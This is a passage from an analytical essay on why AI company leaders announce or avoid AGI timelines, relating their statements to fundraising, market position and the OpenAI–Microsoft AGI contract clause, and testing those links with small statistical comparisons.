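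Mensch announces dates for Mistral and for Europe rather than for AGI. In May 2026 he told a French parliamentary inquiry that the next 24 months would decide whether Europe kept a meaningful share of the economic value of AI, according to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*. A two-year deadline gives governments and customers much the same reason to hurry as an early AGI date would, and it encourages them to spend their money with a European supplier. Mistral had announced a €3 billion funding round in September and planned to raise more.

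Economic theory suggests that an open-weight publisher in need of investors would take a position far from the average, and Mistral did. But Mensch may believe what he says. He had worked at Google DeepMind, whose leaders expected AGI, so he had heard the opposite view from people he presumably respected. Evidence of his views from before he founded Mistral in 2023 would show whether he already held this opinion.

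### AGI as a mission without a date

Liang has talked about AGI since DeepSeek began. In Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview about his hedge fund's move into AI, he called AGI probably one of the hardest things his team could do next. In July 2024 he told the same outlet that AGI might take two, five or ten years but would come within our lifetimes. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* notes that the hedge fund was then paying for everything and that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money.

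By May 2026 DeepSeek was raising a great deal of money. The Low Down (2026) reports that its first outside funding round brought in 50 billion yuan, 40% of it from Liang, and translates part of a leaked record of his meeting with investors. Liang became less specific about when AGI would arrive, even though investors asked him directly. If a need for capital produces early dates, he should have become more specific.

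Two investors asked Liang when he expected a breakthrough in continual learning, in which a model keeps acquiring knowledge after its training ends. Liang considered this the main obstacle to general intelligence, which he thought would follow easily once someone overcame it. He told the second investor that nobody in the world had found a method that really worked. He did give dates for other things, and expected Chinese laboratories to largely fix their shortage of high-quality training data within a year.

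This is some of the best evidence against a simple link between fundraising and early dates, because the same person faced the question with and without outside money at stake. But Liang has not confirmed the record, and The Low Down published only selected answers. Investors had also fully subscribed the round, so he may not have needed to persuade them.

Liang's description of how AGI would arrive fits a follower's interests better. He told investors that there would be "no critical point", that model companies could not take most of the profit from AI, and that the gap between competitors was a matter of time and cost. ChinaTalk remarks that a follower has an interest in hoping the race is far from over. But Liang also called progress "non-linear", because AI can speed up AI research. That would let a leader pull away, so the claim is awkward for a follower to make to its investors, which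 makes it more convincing. He also put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into DeepSeek, which is good evidence that he believes in the company, but not of when he expects AGI.

Moonshot and Zhipu also treat AGI as a long project. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot and leads work on its Kimi models, told Tencent News in March 2024 that what mattered was how AI would change the world over the next 10 to 20 years. In a 2025 interview he used the physicist David Deutsch's phrase "the beginning of infinity", the idea that every solved problem leads to new ones, which would mean that AI research has no end for a rival to reach first.

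Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University. Its chief scientist, Tang Jie, said in January 2026 that its founders had asked in 2019 whether they could make machines think "even just a little bit, like humans", according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Zhipu had listed its shares in Hong Kong a few days earlier. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, came closer to a dated forecast in September 2025, when he told reporters that AI might surpass people in one or several respects by 2030 but would probably still be far behind in many others. That was a cautious forecast for a company about to sell shares. Zhipu may have benefited from looking realistic beside its American rivals, though almost any date would have served its interests.

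### Alibaba's path to superintelligence

Alibaba is the hardest of these companies to classify, because it is a cloud company as well as an open-weight publisher. Both positions suggested that its leaders would rarely give exact dates, and they rarely have. But Wu talks about AGI much more enthusiastically than Amazon's Andy Jassy does. On an earnings call in February 2025, Wu told shareholders that pursuing AGI was Alibaba's primary goal.

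At the company's annual cloud conference that September, he said that achieving AGI "now appears inevitable" and would be only a beginning. He used "AGI" to mean a system with human-like general cognitive abilities, which he said could free people from 80% of routine work. He expected superintelligence to follow and described three stages leading to it. In the first, models learn from what people have written. In the second, which he said had already begun, they use tools and write software to carry out tasks that people set. In the third, they improve themselves until they surpass people.

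The third stage requires models to learn continuously from their own work. They also need raw data from the physical world, because human summaries leave too much out. Wu gave the example of a car company planning its next car. Its managers rely on customer surveys and brainstorming, while an AI with direct access to all the data from the company's vehicles might design a better one.

Both requirements would bring business to Alibaba's cloud. Companies would have to connect their factories, vehicles and records to AI systems, which would run and retrain constantly on rented computers. Wu predicted that the world might end up with only five or six "super AI clouds" and presented Alibaba as one of them. Jassy's forecast of six to eight competing models would also leave a market for what Amazon sells. Neither forecast depends on which laboratory reaches AGI first.

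A roadmap without a year also suits this business. Each stage justifies more spending on data centers, and customers can't call the plan a failure for missing a date. Wu did give dates for construction. He announced a three-year, 380-billion-yuan investment plan and expected Alibaba's data centers to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, or about 26% more each year. That growth is fast but doesn't require superintelligence.

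NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* connects Alibaba's soaring share price to the speech. But the company announced a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia, a new flagship model and more data centers on the same day, so the share price can't show how much investors valued the mention of superintelligence.

In November 2025, Wu listed the stages slightly differently, as the emergence of intelligence, AGI and superintelligence (Zhang, 2025). In September he had placed the industry in the second stage. If he meant the same stages, the AGI stage had already begun by September, yet at that time he had only called AGI inevitable. More probably, he simplified the list for a different audience.

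A year later, Wu described the future differently, predicting that machines would ultimately do 99.9% of cognitive work. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) reports the prediction, and its account of the speech mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The percentage probably comes from a calculation about the quantity of thinking rather than about what machines are able to do. In Alibaba (2026), a company press release, Wu puts machine thinking at under 3% of human thinking and imagines it growing to 1,000 times human thinking. Machines would then do 1,000 of every 1,001 parts of the total, or 99.9%. They could reach that share by answering billions of easy questions while people still did the hardest work.

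Wu could have calculated a date from these figures. Growth from 3% of human thinking to 1,000 times human thinking is a factor of about 33,000, or 15 doublings. In 2025 he said that the number of tokens customers used was doubling every two or three months. If machine thinking grew that fast from September 2026, it would reach 1,000 times human thinking between early 2029 and mid-2030. Such growth would be hard to sustain, and Wu may have left out a date because he doubted it would last. Instead he promised more than 20 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2032, and whether Alibaba meets that target is largely within its control.

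The press release also describes an early version of the third stage. Alibaba let its Qwen3.8-Max model work on improving its own training for a month without human help. After 33 cycles, the model's score on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis rose from 40 to 45. A company that wanted to announce an early AGI date could have cited this result.

Alibaba's market position explains why it gives no AGI date better than it explains Wu's enthusiasm for AGI. Amazon also has a huge cloud business, but Jassy shows no such enthusiasm. One difference is that Alibaba's own models are among the most widely used in the world, so it has to attract researchers who want to work on AGI, while Amazon can rent computers to Anthropic. Alibaba was also looking for new sources of growth, which *Alibaba forges Token Foundry as it hammers AI ambitions into shape* (Chen, 2026) gives as the background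 to a new AI unit that put Wu at the center of its strategy in June 2026. Wu may also expect more from AI than Jassy does.

China's other large internet companies have been more cautious. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, said in May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away. Tencent's Pony Ma said in 2023 that producing the light bulb a month earlier mattered little over the course of an industrial revolution.

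### Policy, chips and missing interviews

Chinese government policy could also explain why these companies rarely name a year. It favors using AI in industry and public services, and a company that depends on official goodwill has reason to talk about the same things. Alibaba Cloud's *数字政府2.0* (2026), a presentation on digital government, quotes the 15th Five-Year Plan on taking the lead in industrial applications of AI. It suggests using AI to answer questions about public services, draft documents and monitor risks. But policy didn't prevent Wu from discussing superintelligence in his conference speech, so Alibaba may choose its language for each audience. Chinese policy also can't explain Mensch's views.

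A shortage of advanced chips gives Chinese laboratories an honest reason not to promise that they will build AGI soon. When leaders from Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and Zhipu appeared together in January 2026, they put the chance of China taking the lead at no more than 20%, according to Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026). But a laboratory without enough chips can still predict that an American one will reach AGI in 2028. It may choose not to publish that forecast because doing so would make its own prospects look worse.

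Some of the silence about AGI dates comes from a lack of questions. Liang had given only two media interviews by January 2025, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, while American executives appear on podcasts frequently. Even if everyone gave a date whenever asked, a count of published dates would make the Americans look bolder. A lack of questions can't explain Liang's answers in May 2026, when investors did ask.

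Translation adds errors too. *Ali Wu Yongming* (GMT8 Press, 2025) calls AGI "now a certainty", which is firmer than "appears inevitable", and wrongly attributes the speech to Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder. Even an accurate translation can mislead readers about how seriously a speaker means the term. In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), the blogger afraw describes a "faith gap" in China, where people constantly talk about AGI without believing in it. Afraw considered Wu's speech the first serious attempt by a major Chinese technology company to win people over to superintelligence. These are one observer's impressions, but they are reason not to treat every Chinese mention of AGI as a forecast.

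### When publishers close their models

If giving models away shapes what a company says about AGI, its language should change when it stops giving them away. Several publishers of open-weight models have charged for some of their best models, as Meta now does. Mistral kept the weights of its first Large model private in February 2024 and did the same with Medium 3 in May 2025. Its CEO, Arthur Mensch, rejected AGI two months after the Large release, and he was still dismissing warnings about extreme risks in 2026, after Mistral had opened the weights of Large 3. His language doesn't seem to have changed with Mistral's licensing.

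Alibaba launched its flagship model, Qwen3-Max, on the day of Wu's superintelligence speech and offered it only through its cloud and its chat service. Geopolitechs calls the model open-source but directs readers only to those two services. Wu was therefore praising openness while keeping his most capable model closed. This makes commercial sense because free models bring developers to Alibaba's cloud, where they can pay to use the best one.

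In July 2025, Moonshot and Zhipu both released the weights of their flagship models, after selling earlier ones as closed services. Moonshot's Yang was already talking about AI in terms of decades when Kimi was closed. DeepSeek has released all its models openly since R1, so its release policy had not changed when Liang went from giving a range of years for AGI to giving no date.

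## Comparing the firms: a simple test and published studies

It is easy to find a quotation that fits almost any theory of why executives name AGI dates, so this test counts firms under a fixed rule to leave less room for choosing examples. A firm counts as a "yes" if its chief executive, in their latest statement about AGI, said that human-level or stronger AI would arrive within three years or had already arrived. Later dates, silence and disbelief all count as "no". If needing money leads executives to name early dates, firms that depend on outside capital should have more yeses than firms that can pay for AI from other businesses.

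| Firm | Chief executive's latest statement | Within three years? | Depends on outside capital? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman, August 2026: OpenAI will declare internally by December that it has AGI | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Amodei, January 2026: his forecast of 2026 or 2027 won't be far off | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceX/xAI | Musk, August 2026: superhuman at "anything digital" by the end of 2027 | Yes | Yes |
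| Safe Superintelligence | Sutskever, November 2025: 5 to 20 years | No | Yes |
| Mistral | Mensch, April 2024: doesn't believe in AGI | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Liang, May 2026: no critical point, no date | No | Yes |
| Google | Pichai, June 2025: slightly after 2030 | No | No |
| Microsoft | Nadella, November 2026: no date | No | No |
| Amazon | Jassy, October 2026: no date for AGI | No | No |
| Alibaba | Wu, September 2026: no date | No | No |

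Even a simple rule needs some judgment. Musk's newest statement, that AGI would come with Grok 5, doesn't include a year, so his row uses the dated post from two weeks earlier. Ingham's shortened headline alone would have led to coding him as a "no". Nadella has compared AI to an Industrial Revolution compressed from about 200 years into 20 or 25, according to Bytepawn's *What Ilya Sutskever, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman think about AI progress*. That comparison is about productivity, not about when AI will match people. DeepSeek counts as dependent because outsiders supplied 60% of its 2026 funding round. The table leaves out Meta because Zuckerberg's views on timing would need separate research.

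### Fisher's exact test

Half of the firms that depend on outside capital are yeses, and none of the others are:

| | Yes | No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on outside capital | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Pays from existing businesses | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 7 | 10 |

Fisher's exact test gives the chance of a gap at least this large if dependence on outside capital had nothing to do with the answers. Three of the ten firms answered yes, and all three are among the six that depend on outside capital. There are 120 ways to place three yeses among ten firms, and in 20 of them all three land among those six. Chance alone would therefore produce this result about 17% of the time.

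In general, let *a* and *b* be the numbers of yeses and noes in the first row, *c* and *d* the numbers in the second, and *n* the total. The probability of a particular table is

*p = C(a + b, a) × C(c + d, c) / C(n, a + c)*,

where *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Here it is C(6, 3) × C(4, 0) / C(10, 3) = 20 × 1 / 120. The test then adds the probabilities of any tables that would fit the theory even better. There are none here, because all the yeses are already in the first row. Including equally unlikely results in the opposite direction would raise the figure to 20%.

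Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they rule out luck. But there are too few firms here to reach that threshold. With three yeses and groups of six and four, the lowest result the test could give is 17%, so missing the threshold doesn't count against the theory.

### Recoding the disputed cases

Google is especially hard to classify. Pichai's date is too late to count as a yes, but Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade, and the end of 2029 is about three years away. Google could also move to the other group, since Alphabet sold notes and shares in the third quarter to cover its capital spending.

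Microsoft would count as a yes if Suleyman speaks for it, because in February 2026 he expected AI to automate most office tasks within 18 months. The case for Alibaba is weaker. Wu's growth figures imply that his 1,000-fold forecast would be reached between early 2029 and mid-2030. A generous coder could count that as a yes, although Wu never gave such a date himself.

Safe Superintelligence had no product when Sutskever gave his forecast, so it may not belong in a comparison of companies that sell AI. It also arguably had no urgent need for more capital, since it had $3 billion and few customers to serve.

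| Change | Yeses among dependent firms | Yeses among the others | Chance of a gap at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 17% |
| Google, Microsoft or Alibaba becomes a yes (any one of them) | 3 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 45% |
| Google depends on outside capital | 3 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 29% |
| Safe Superintelligence is left out | 3 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 12% |
| Safe Superintelligence doesn't need outside capital | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 8% |
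| SpaceX doesn't need outside capital | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 50% |
| Google, Microsoft and Alibaba all become yeses | 3 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 93% |
| Safe Superintelligence is left out and DeepSeek doesn't need outside capital | 3 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 4.8% |

The last two rows show how easily the result changes. Recoding three cloud companies reverses the gap, so that the self-funded firms are more likely to give early dates. Two other changes, both defensible, bring the figure just under 5%. A researcher could publish the last row to argue that capital matters, or the row above it to argue the opposite.

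Adding more firms doesn't settle the matter either. If Moonshot and Zhipu are added to the dependent firms and Baidu and Tencent to the others, all as noes, the figure is 15%. Adding Nvidia as well raises it to 34%, because Huang said in March 2026 that AGI had already arrived.

The test is only an illustration, partly because it treats the firms' answers as independent. Altman, Musk and Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, and Amodei worked there before he started Anthropic. Executives also hear one another's forecasts and are asked about them. If the three yeses are one shared opinion, there are only eight independent answers, four from each group. That single yes would then come from a dependent firm half the time by chance.

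News outlets favor bold quotes and cover some executives far more than others. The statements also differ in age. Mensch's is from April 2024 and Pichai's from June 2025, while Altman's and Musk's are from August 2026, after models had improved a great deal. The Davos panel in January 2026 is probably a better comparison than the whole table, because Amodei and Hassabis answered the same moderator on the same day. Amodei's date was several years earlier than Hassabis's.

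The three-year rule also doesn't account for whether a speaker has moved a date. It is based only on how far away the date is, so an executive who postpones a forecast by a year every year gets the same code each time. In the April 2024 interview that Marcus quotes, Musk guessed that AI's total computing would exceed that of all humans in five years. In July 2026 he again estimated that AI would overtake humanity as a whole in about five years.

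### Capital, profits or closeness to the best models

Need for capital can't be enough to produce an early date, because Safe Superintelligence, Mistral and DeepSeek all raised money without giving one. Dividing the firms by how close they are to the best models as well gives a clearer pattern:

| | Depends on outside capital | Pays from existing businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the best models | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI: 3 yeses of 3 | Google: 0 of 1 |
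| Further behind, or no released model | Safe Superintelligence, Mistral, DeepSeek: 0 of 3 | Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba: 0 of 3 |

Closeness to the best models fits better than need for capital does. Three of the four close firms are yeses, compared with none of the other six, and a gap that large would arise by chance only 3% of the time. But this result depends on counting xAI as close. Musk himself ranked it behind the leaders in September, and IT之家 reports that he also said Grok 4.7's handling of images and other media needed fixing. If xAI counts as further behind, that chance rises to 18%.

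All three firms that need capital *and* are close to the best models got a yes, and none of the other seven did. This would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if someone had chosen the rule in advance. But the rule was chosen after looking at the answers, which makes the figure almost meaningless, because any description that singles out OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would fit just as well.

The case for capital therefore depends heavily on Google, the only firm with both some of the best models and a large income from other businesses. If Pichai now said 2028, all four close firms would be yeses and the other six noes, so closeness alone would explain the whole table. The figure for capital would rise to 45%. A new date from Google would therefore be more informative than several more from Musk.

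The table can't separate the effect of needing capital from the effect of having little profit to protect. All four self-funded firms have large profits that AGI could threaten, while most of the firms that depend on outside money have little profit to lose. Google and SpaceX now have both profits and a need for outside money, but that change is too recent to help separate the two effects.

### Studies of executives' essays

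Published studies focus more on how executives write than on the dates they give. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman's is about 1,000 words long and confident throughout, while Amodei's is about ten times as long and full of qualifications. Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, a close-reading method that connects an author's word choice to their power and position.

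Despite their different styles, Barkett finds the same four moves in both essays:

- **Disowning prophecy and then prophesying.** Amodei objects to grandiose talk about AI, then predicts that it could double the human lifespan.
- **Making AGI seem inevitable.** Altman presents an Intelligence Age as the successor to the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages.
- **Admitting risks without changing the forecast.** Altman accepts that jobs will change, then points out that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.
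- **Making the company seem necessary.** Neither essay discusses investors, revenue or competitors, but the future each describes needs someone to build very powerful AI.

Barkett argues that rivals have good reasons to sound different, so the similarity must come partly from the position their companies share. But because both companies are in that position, Barkett would need to show that the four moves are missing from essays by people in other positions. Nadella's 2026 essays would be good ones to check. Barkett acknowledges the lack of a contrasting firm and suggests studying Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. He also accepts that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the similarity.

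The study doesn't test AGI dates, and Altman's and Amodei's dates differed even while their rhetoric matched. In his essay, Altman said superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which would be 2030 to 2032 if he meant 2,000 to 3,000 days. Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. If the firms had been classified in 2024 by whether their dates fell within three years, Anthropic might have been a yes and OpenAI a no.

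Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, used a larger sample and a numerical score. He listed 19 influential executives and investors, then analyzed 14 texts by the seven who had written most on the subject. He wanted to measure excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. The score is

*adherence = pro − anti*,

where *pro* and *anti* are weighted counts of sentences per 1,000 words. Suppose a 2,000-word essay contains six sentences that present technology as the main driver of progress, which have a weight of 2, and four that put too much emphasis on efficiency, which have a weight of 1. They add 6 and 2 points to the *pro* side. Proposing a technical fix for a risk also adds to that side, while proposing a law or another non-technical remedy adds to the *anti* side.

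Market position doesn't predict the scores well. The highest include Altman's 2024 essay, a 2025 post by Pichai, and texts by the investors Marc Andreessen and Vinod Khosla. The lowest include a 2023 speech by Amodei. Altman and Amodei both lead challengers but are near opposite ends of the scale, and Pichai, who heads a hyperscaler, is near the top. Scores rose over time for five of the seven authors, whose jobs differed, which suggests a common cause such as the success of ChatGPT. Pérez-Urbina also warns that texts by the same author may differ because they were meant for different audiences.

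The sample can't show much about cloud companies. It contains nothing by Nadella or Jassy, and both of Suleyman's texts appeared before he joined Microsoft in March 2024, so Pichai is the only person writing as a cloud company executive. Pérez-Urbina also excluded most interviews and short posts, where executives usually give AGI dates. Musk and Hassabis had no eligible texts.

Barkett and Pérez-Urbina study the same essays by Altman and Amodei, but they disagree about Amodei's. Barkett thinks Amodei's warnings do not restrain his predictions. Pérez-Urbina classifies the essay as "benign" optimism because Amodei tempers his hopes with serious arguments against relying on technology alone. Each study has a single author, and this disagreement shows how much the results depend on who reads the essays.

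### Claims about motives

The suspicion that money drives AGI dates appears in a theoretical paper, *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025). He defines "deep hype" as a long-lasting exaggeration about a future too distant and vague for anyone to check now. After listing forecasts by Legg, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, he writes that shifting timelines "often reflect funding cycles", competition and the need to stay ahead.

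He doesn't compare the forecasts with the dates of any funding rounds. Legg's forecast also fits the theory poorly, because his date stayed the same after Google bought DeepMind. The theory is hard to refute. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that near dates create urgency and distant ones let companies avoid accountability, so either kind of date fits the theory. To be testable, it would have to predict which kind a company would choose, and when.

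The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry, similarly argues that promises of AGI have a "market-boosting function" because they keep money flowing into data centers. That effect is plausible, but it isn't necessarily why company leaders make the promises. Microsoft and Amazon also benefit from spending on AI, yet Nadella and Jassy avoid giving dates. The institute also says that AI firms constantly claim AGI is "months or weeks away", but one source it cites, Altman's January 2025 blog post, gave no date for AGI.

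*AGI Hype*, a post on an online forum, calls talk of AGI a fundraising tool and a distraction for policymakers. It argues that companies gain if governments prepare for AGI that never arrives, because ordinary AI products then escape strict rules on copyright, transparency and market power. The post concedes that nobody can present evidence of what executives intend. Private messages and spending plans sometimes do provide such evidence, but the post offers none, so it establishes only a possible motive.

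In November 2025, the presenters of TBPN, a daily technology talk show, charted AI leaders by how much they believed in AGI and how much their companies needed AI in order to keep gaining value. Altman and Amodei scored high on both. The presenters thought Pichai and Musk believed in AGI but needed it less, because Google and Musk's other companies already had strong businesses. They thought Oracle's Larry Ellison needed it but didn't believe in it.

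The chart is more useful than a simple ranking because it allows belief and need to differ. But the presenters placed people by intuition, and they sometimes inferred beliefs from how a company made money. They reasoned that if Huang believed in AGI, he would keep Nvidia's chips and train his own models. The same reasoning would make Musk a skeptic, since SpaceX leases computers to Anthropic and Google. Inferring belief from a company's business also guarantees some connection between the two.

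Large investments have the same problem when used as evidence of belief. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a few hyperscalers have a great deal of capital and few equally attractive places to invest it. Their spending may reflect the structure of the market as much as confidence in early AGI. Bytepawn connects Nadella's interest in flexible data centers to his role as "someone running a hyperscaler, not a research lab". A job can influence what executives pay attention to even when they are sincere.

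Explanations that don't involve money haven't been tested any better. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research program at Cambridge, suggested a selection explanation to Fortune (2025), that people who are optimistic about current methods may be more likely to join the companies using them. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists AGI dates from well-known figures and attributes the differences mainly to the lack of an agreed definition, but it doesn't compare forecasts that use the same definition.

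That list also shows the risk of relying on summaries. It gives Musk's date as 2029 and calls his predictions consistent, although in 2024 he predicted 2025. It puts Geoffrey Hinton's date at 2028 to 2030. Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. He had no AI company to finance, but his date was close to those of people who did.

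## Firms whose position changed

Comparing OpenAI with Amazon can't separate the effect of their finances from differences in their leaders' temperament, training or definitions of AGI. Following one company as its market position changes removes many of those differences. For example, if Musk has always been an optimist, his optimism can't explain why a date changed after SpaceX sold shares to the public.

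But AI also improved during these years, which may have moved every company's dates at once. Suppose a company gave 2034 as its AGI date before it lost its main source of income and 2030 afterward, while a similar company with steady finances moved from 2032 to 2029 over the same period. News that reached everyone probably accounts for three years of the first company's four-year shift, which leaves one year for the loss of income to explain.

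Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It treats each announced date, *A*, as a sum,

*A = f + g + p*,

where *f* stands for the firm's lasting habits, *g* for what the whole industry has learned so far, and *p* for the effect of the firm's market position. Subtracting a firm's earlier date from its later one removes *f*. Subtracting the comparison firm's change then removes *g*, provided the news would have moved both firms equally.

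The method can't correct for results that only one laboratory has seen, for a new definition of AGI, or for a company that changed its business because its leaders had already changed their minds. It also needs dates, but only Musk gave years for similar milestones before and after his company changed. For the others, the comparison relies on how bold their language was.

| Company | What changed | Comparison |
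|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From April 2026, AGI no longer affected its payments to Microsoft | Anthropic and Nvidia, which had no such contract with Microsoft |
| Microsoft | The same contract | Amazon |
| Meta | In 2025 and 2026, it set up a superintelligence laboratory and closed its best models | Google |
| xAI | It joined SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX listed its shares in June | Tesla, which Musk has run as a listed company since 2010 |
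| OpenAI and Anthropic | In 2026, both prepared to list their shares | Meta, listed since 2012 |

### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, reaching AGI would have changed Microsoft's rights under its partnership with OpenAI. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). According to rules that Fortune (2024) quotes, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had attained AGI, which Microsoft's licenses would not cover.

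In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a 2023 agreement defined AGI more concretely. OpenAI would reach it only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in all. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* points out that OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. On this definition, a declaration was probably years away, however good the models were. But the wording Willison quotes requires that the systems "have the ability to generate" the profits, so a convincing forecast might have been enough. One source told The Information that Microsoft would get whatever OpenAI developed by 2030 in any case.

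OpenAI executives reportedly came to see the clause as a way to get a better contract. Threatening to declare AGI could help them get one even if they never declared it. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. OpenAI (2025) published the main terms, which protected Microsoft's access to models and products through 2032 even if AGI came sooner. Several other rights still depended on the panel's verdict:

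| Period | Who would decide | What Microsoft would lose at AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | OpenAI's board | Its license to any technology that counted as AGI |
| 2023 to October 2025 | OpenAI, reportedly using the $100 billion profit test | The same, although one report says it kept access until 2030 |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, then the expert panel | Its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and, before 2030, its access to confidential research methods |
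| Since April 27, 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

Under the October terms, OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. OpenAI was sending Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. If OpenAI took in $40 billion a year, reaching AGI a year sooner would have saved it $8 billion. OpenAI would also have been free to sell its models through other clouds.

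Microsoft's interests were more mixed. It owned 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion, so a 6% rise in OpenAI's value on news of AGI would have made up for a year of lost payments. OpenAI also accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion in unfilled cloud orders, or about $281 billion (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). Microsoft therefore did best if investors thought OpenAI was close to AGI but no panel had confirmed its arrival.

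On April 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft removed the trigger. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI will pay it the same percentage as before through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own sales of OpenAI's models, and Microsoft's license is no longer exclusive.

OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon prompted the talks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Axios' *OpenAI's new Microsoft deal opens door to Amazon* (2026) adds that both companies found the AGI trigger too vague. As far as outsiders can tell, a dispute about cloud sales led the companies to drop the AGI clause, and neither had suddenly changed its mind about AGI. The clause's removal is therefore a better natural experiment than the changes at Meta or xAI.

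### Language before and after the clause

If financial incentives had shaped OpenAI's claims, the company should have claimed AGI eagerly before April 2026 and less eagerly afterward. In July 2024, when OpenAI could still decide alone whether it had reached AGI, it made the modest assessment that it was on the verge of the second of five levels of AI, although it could gain from announcing the fifth.

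Altman was much bolder by December 2025, when he said on a podcast, "Okay, fine, we built AGIs," according to Windows Central. He suggested moving on to superintelligence, and proposed defining it as a system that could be president, run a major company or lead a very large laboratory better than any person, even one helped by AI. In February 2026 he told *Forbes* that OpenAI had "basically" built AGI or come very close, then said he had meant it as a "spiritual statement, not a literal one", according to Gizmodo.

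Altman was more careful on television that month, when he appeared with Jassy to announce Amazon's investment. He refused to give a timeline, though he also called AGI a "near term thing" (CNBC, 2026). On the same day, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed. OpenAI apparently never asked the panel to verify anything, and a spiritual statement to a magazine seems an unlikely first step if it wanted to escape its payments by declaring AGI.

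After the clause ended, OpenAI's claims became bolder. By August Altman expected the company to declare internally by December that it had AGI, and in September Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Siegler, a technology columnist, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term that OpenAI could now use without any downside.

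OpenAI's financial interest in declaring AGI early would lead us to expect the opposite. This fits better with another effect of the clause. While billions of dollars depended on the word "AGI", a clear public claim could have started a legal fight, so OpenAI's leaders had a reason to stay vague or retract their claims. Brockman's answer suggests that he had the old contract in mind. But he used the word "spiritual", as Altman had in February, so the two men hedged in much the same way before and after the contract changed.

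The change looks larger or smaller depending on whose view a news report describes. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that the company said GPT-6 Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, but Axios had presented this as Brockman's personal belief.

| Company | Before April 27, 2026 | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Basically" built AGI, or very close to it; no timeline | Will declare AGI internally by December; "the AGI era" |
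| Anthropic | Powerful AI in 2026 or 2027, or not far off | Something terrifying could happen within months |
| Nvidia | AGI has arrived, by one low standard | AGI has arrived for many tasks |
| Microsoft | Not "anywhere close" to AGI | Nadella is "AGI-pilled" |
| Amazon | The biggest technological change of our lifetimes; no AGI date | Most business software will rely heavily on AI in five to seven years; no AGI date |

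Anthropic's language also became more urgent, although its contracts hadn't changed in this way. In March, Jensen Huang said that AGI was here. 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026) describes an August earnings call on which he repeated the claim but limited it to many tasks. So talk of AGI in the present tense was already spreading through the industry. OpenAI's boldest statements also came around the launch of a much better model, four months after the clause ended. The end of the clause may have made Brockman's remark easier to make, but it probably wasn't the main reason for it.

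The evidence that market position affects what a company says about AGI is stronger at Microsoft. In February 2026, when AGI would still have cost Microsoft money under its contract with OpenAI, Nadella told *Forbes* that nobody was close to AGI and added, "It's not about Sam or me declaring it." By November he was taking AGI seriously enough to discuss its effect on elections. The language of Amazon's Jassy changed much less over those months, as one would expect if the contract had influenced Nadella. But Anthropic had also begun to compete with Microsoft's office software, which gave Nadella another reason to talk about a world with one dominant model.

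An earlier change to the contract, in October 2025, lifted a restriction that had kept Microsoft from pursuing AGI independently. Within weeks, Microsoft announced its Superintelligence Team. Some of its earlier silence about building AGI may therefore have been due to the contract rather than its beliefs. A contract can't explain Amazon's silence, since Amazon had no such restriction and had already set up an AGI laboratory.

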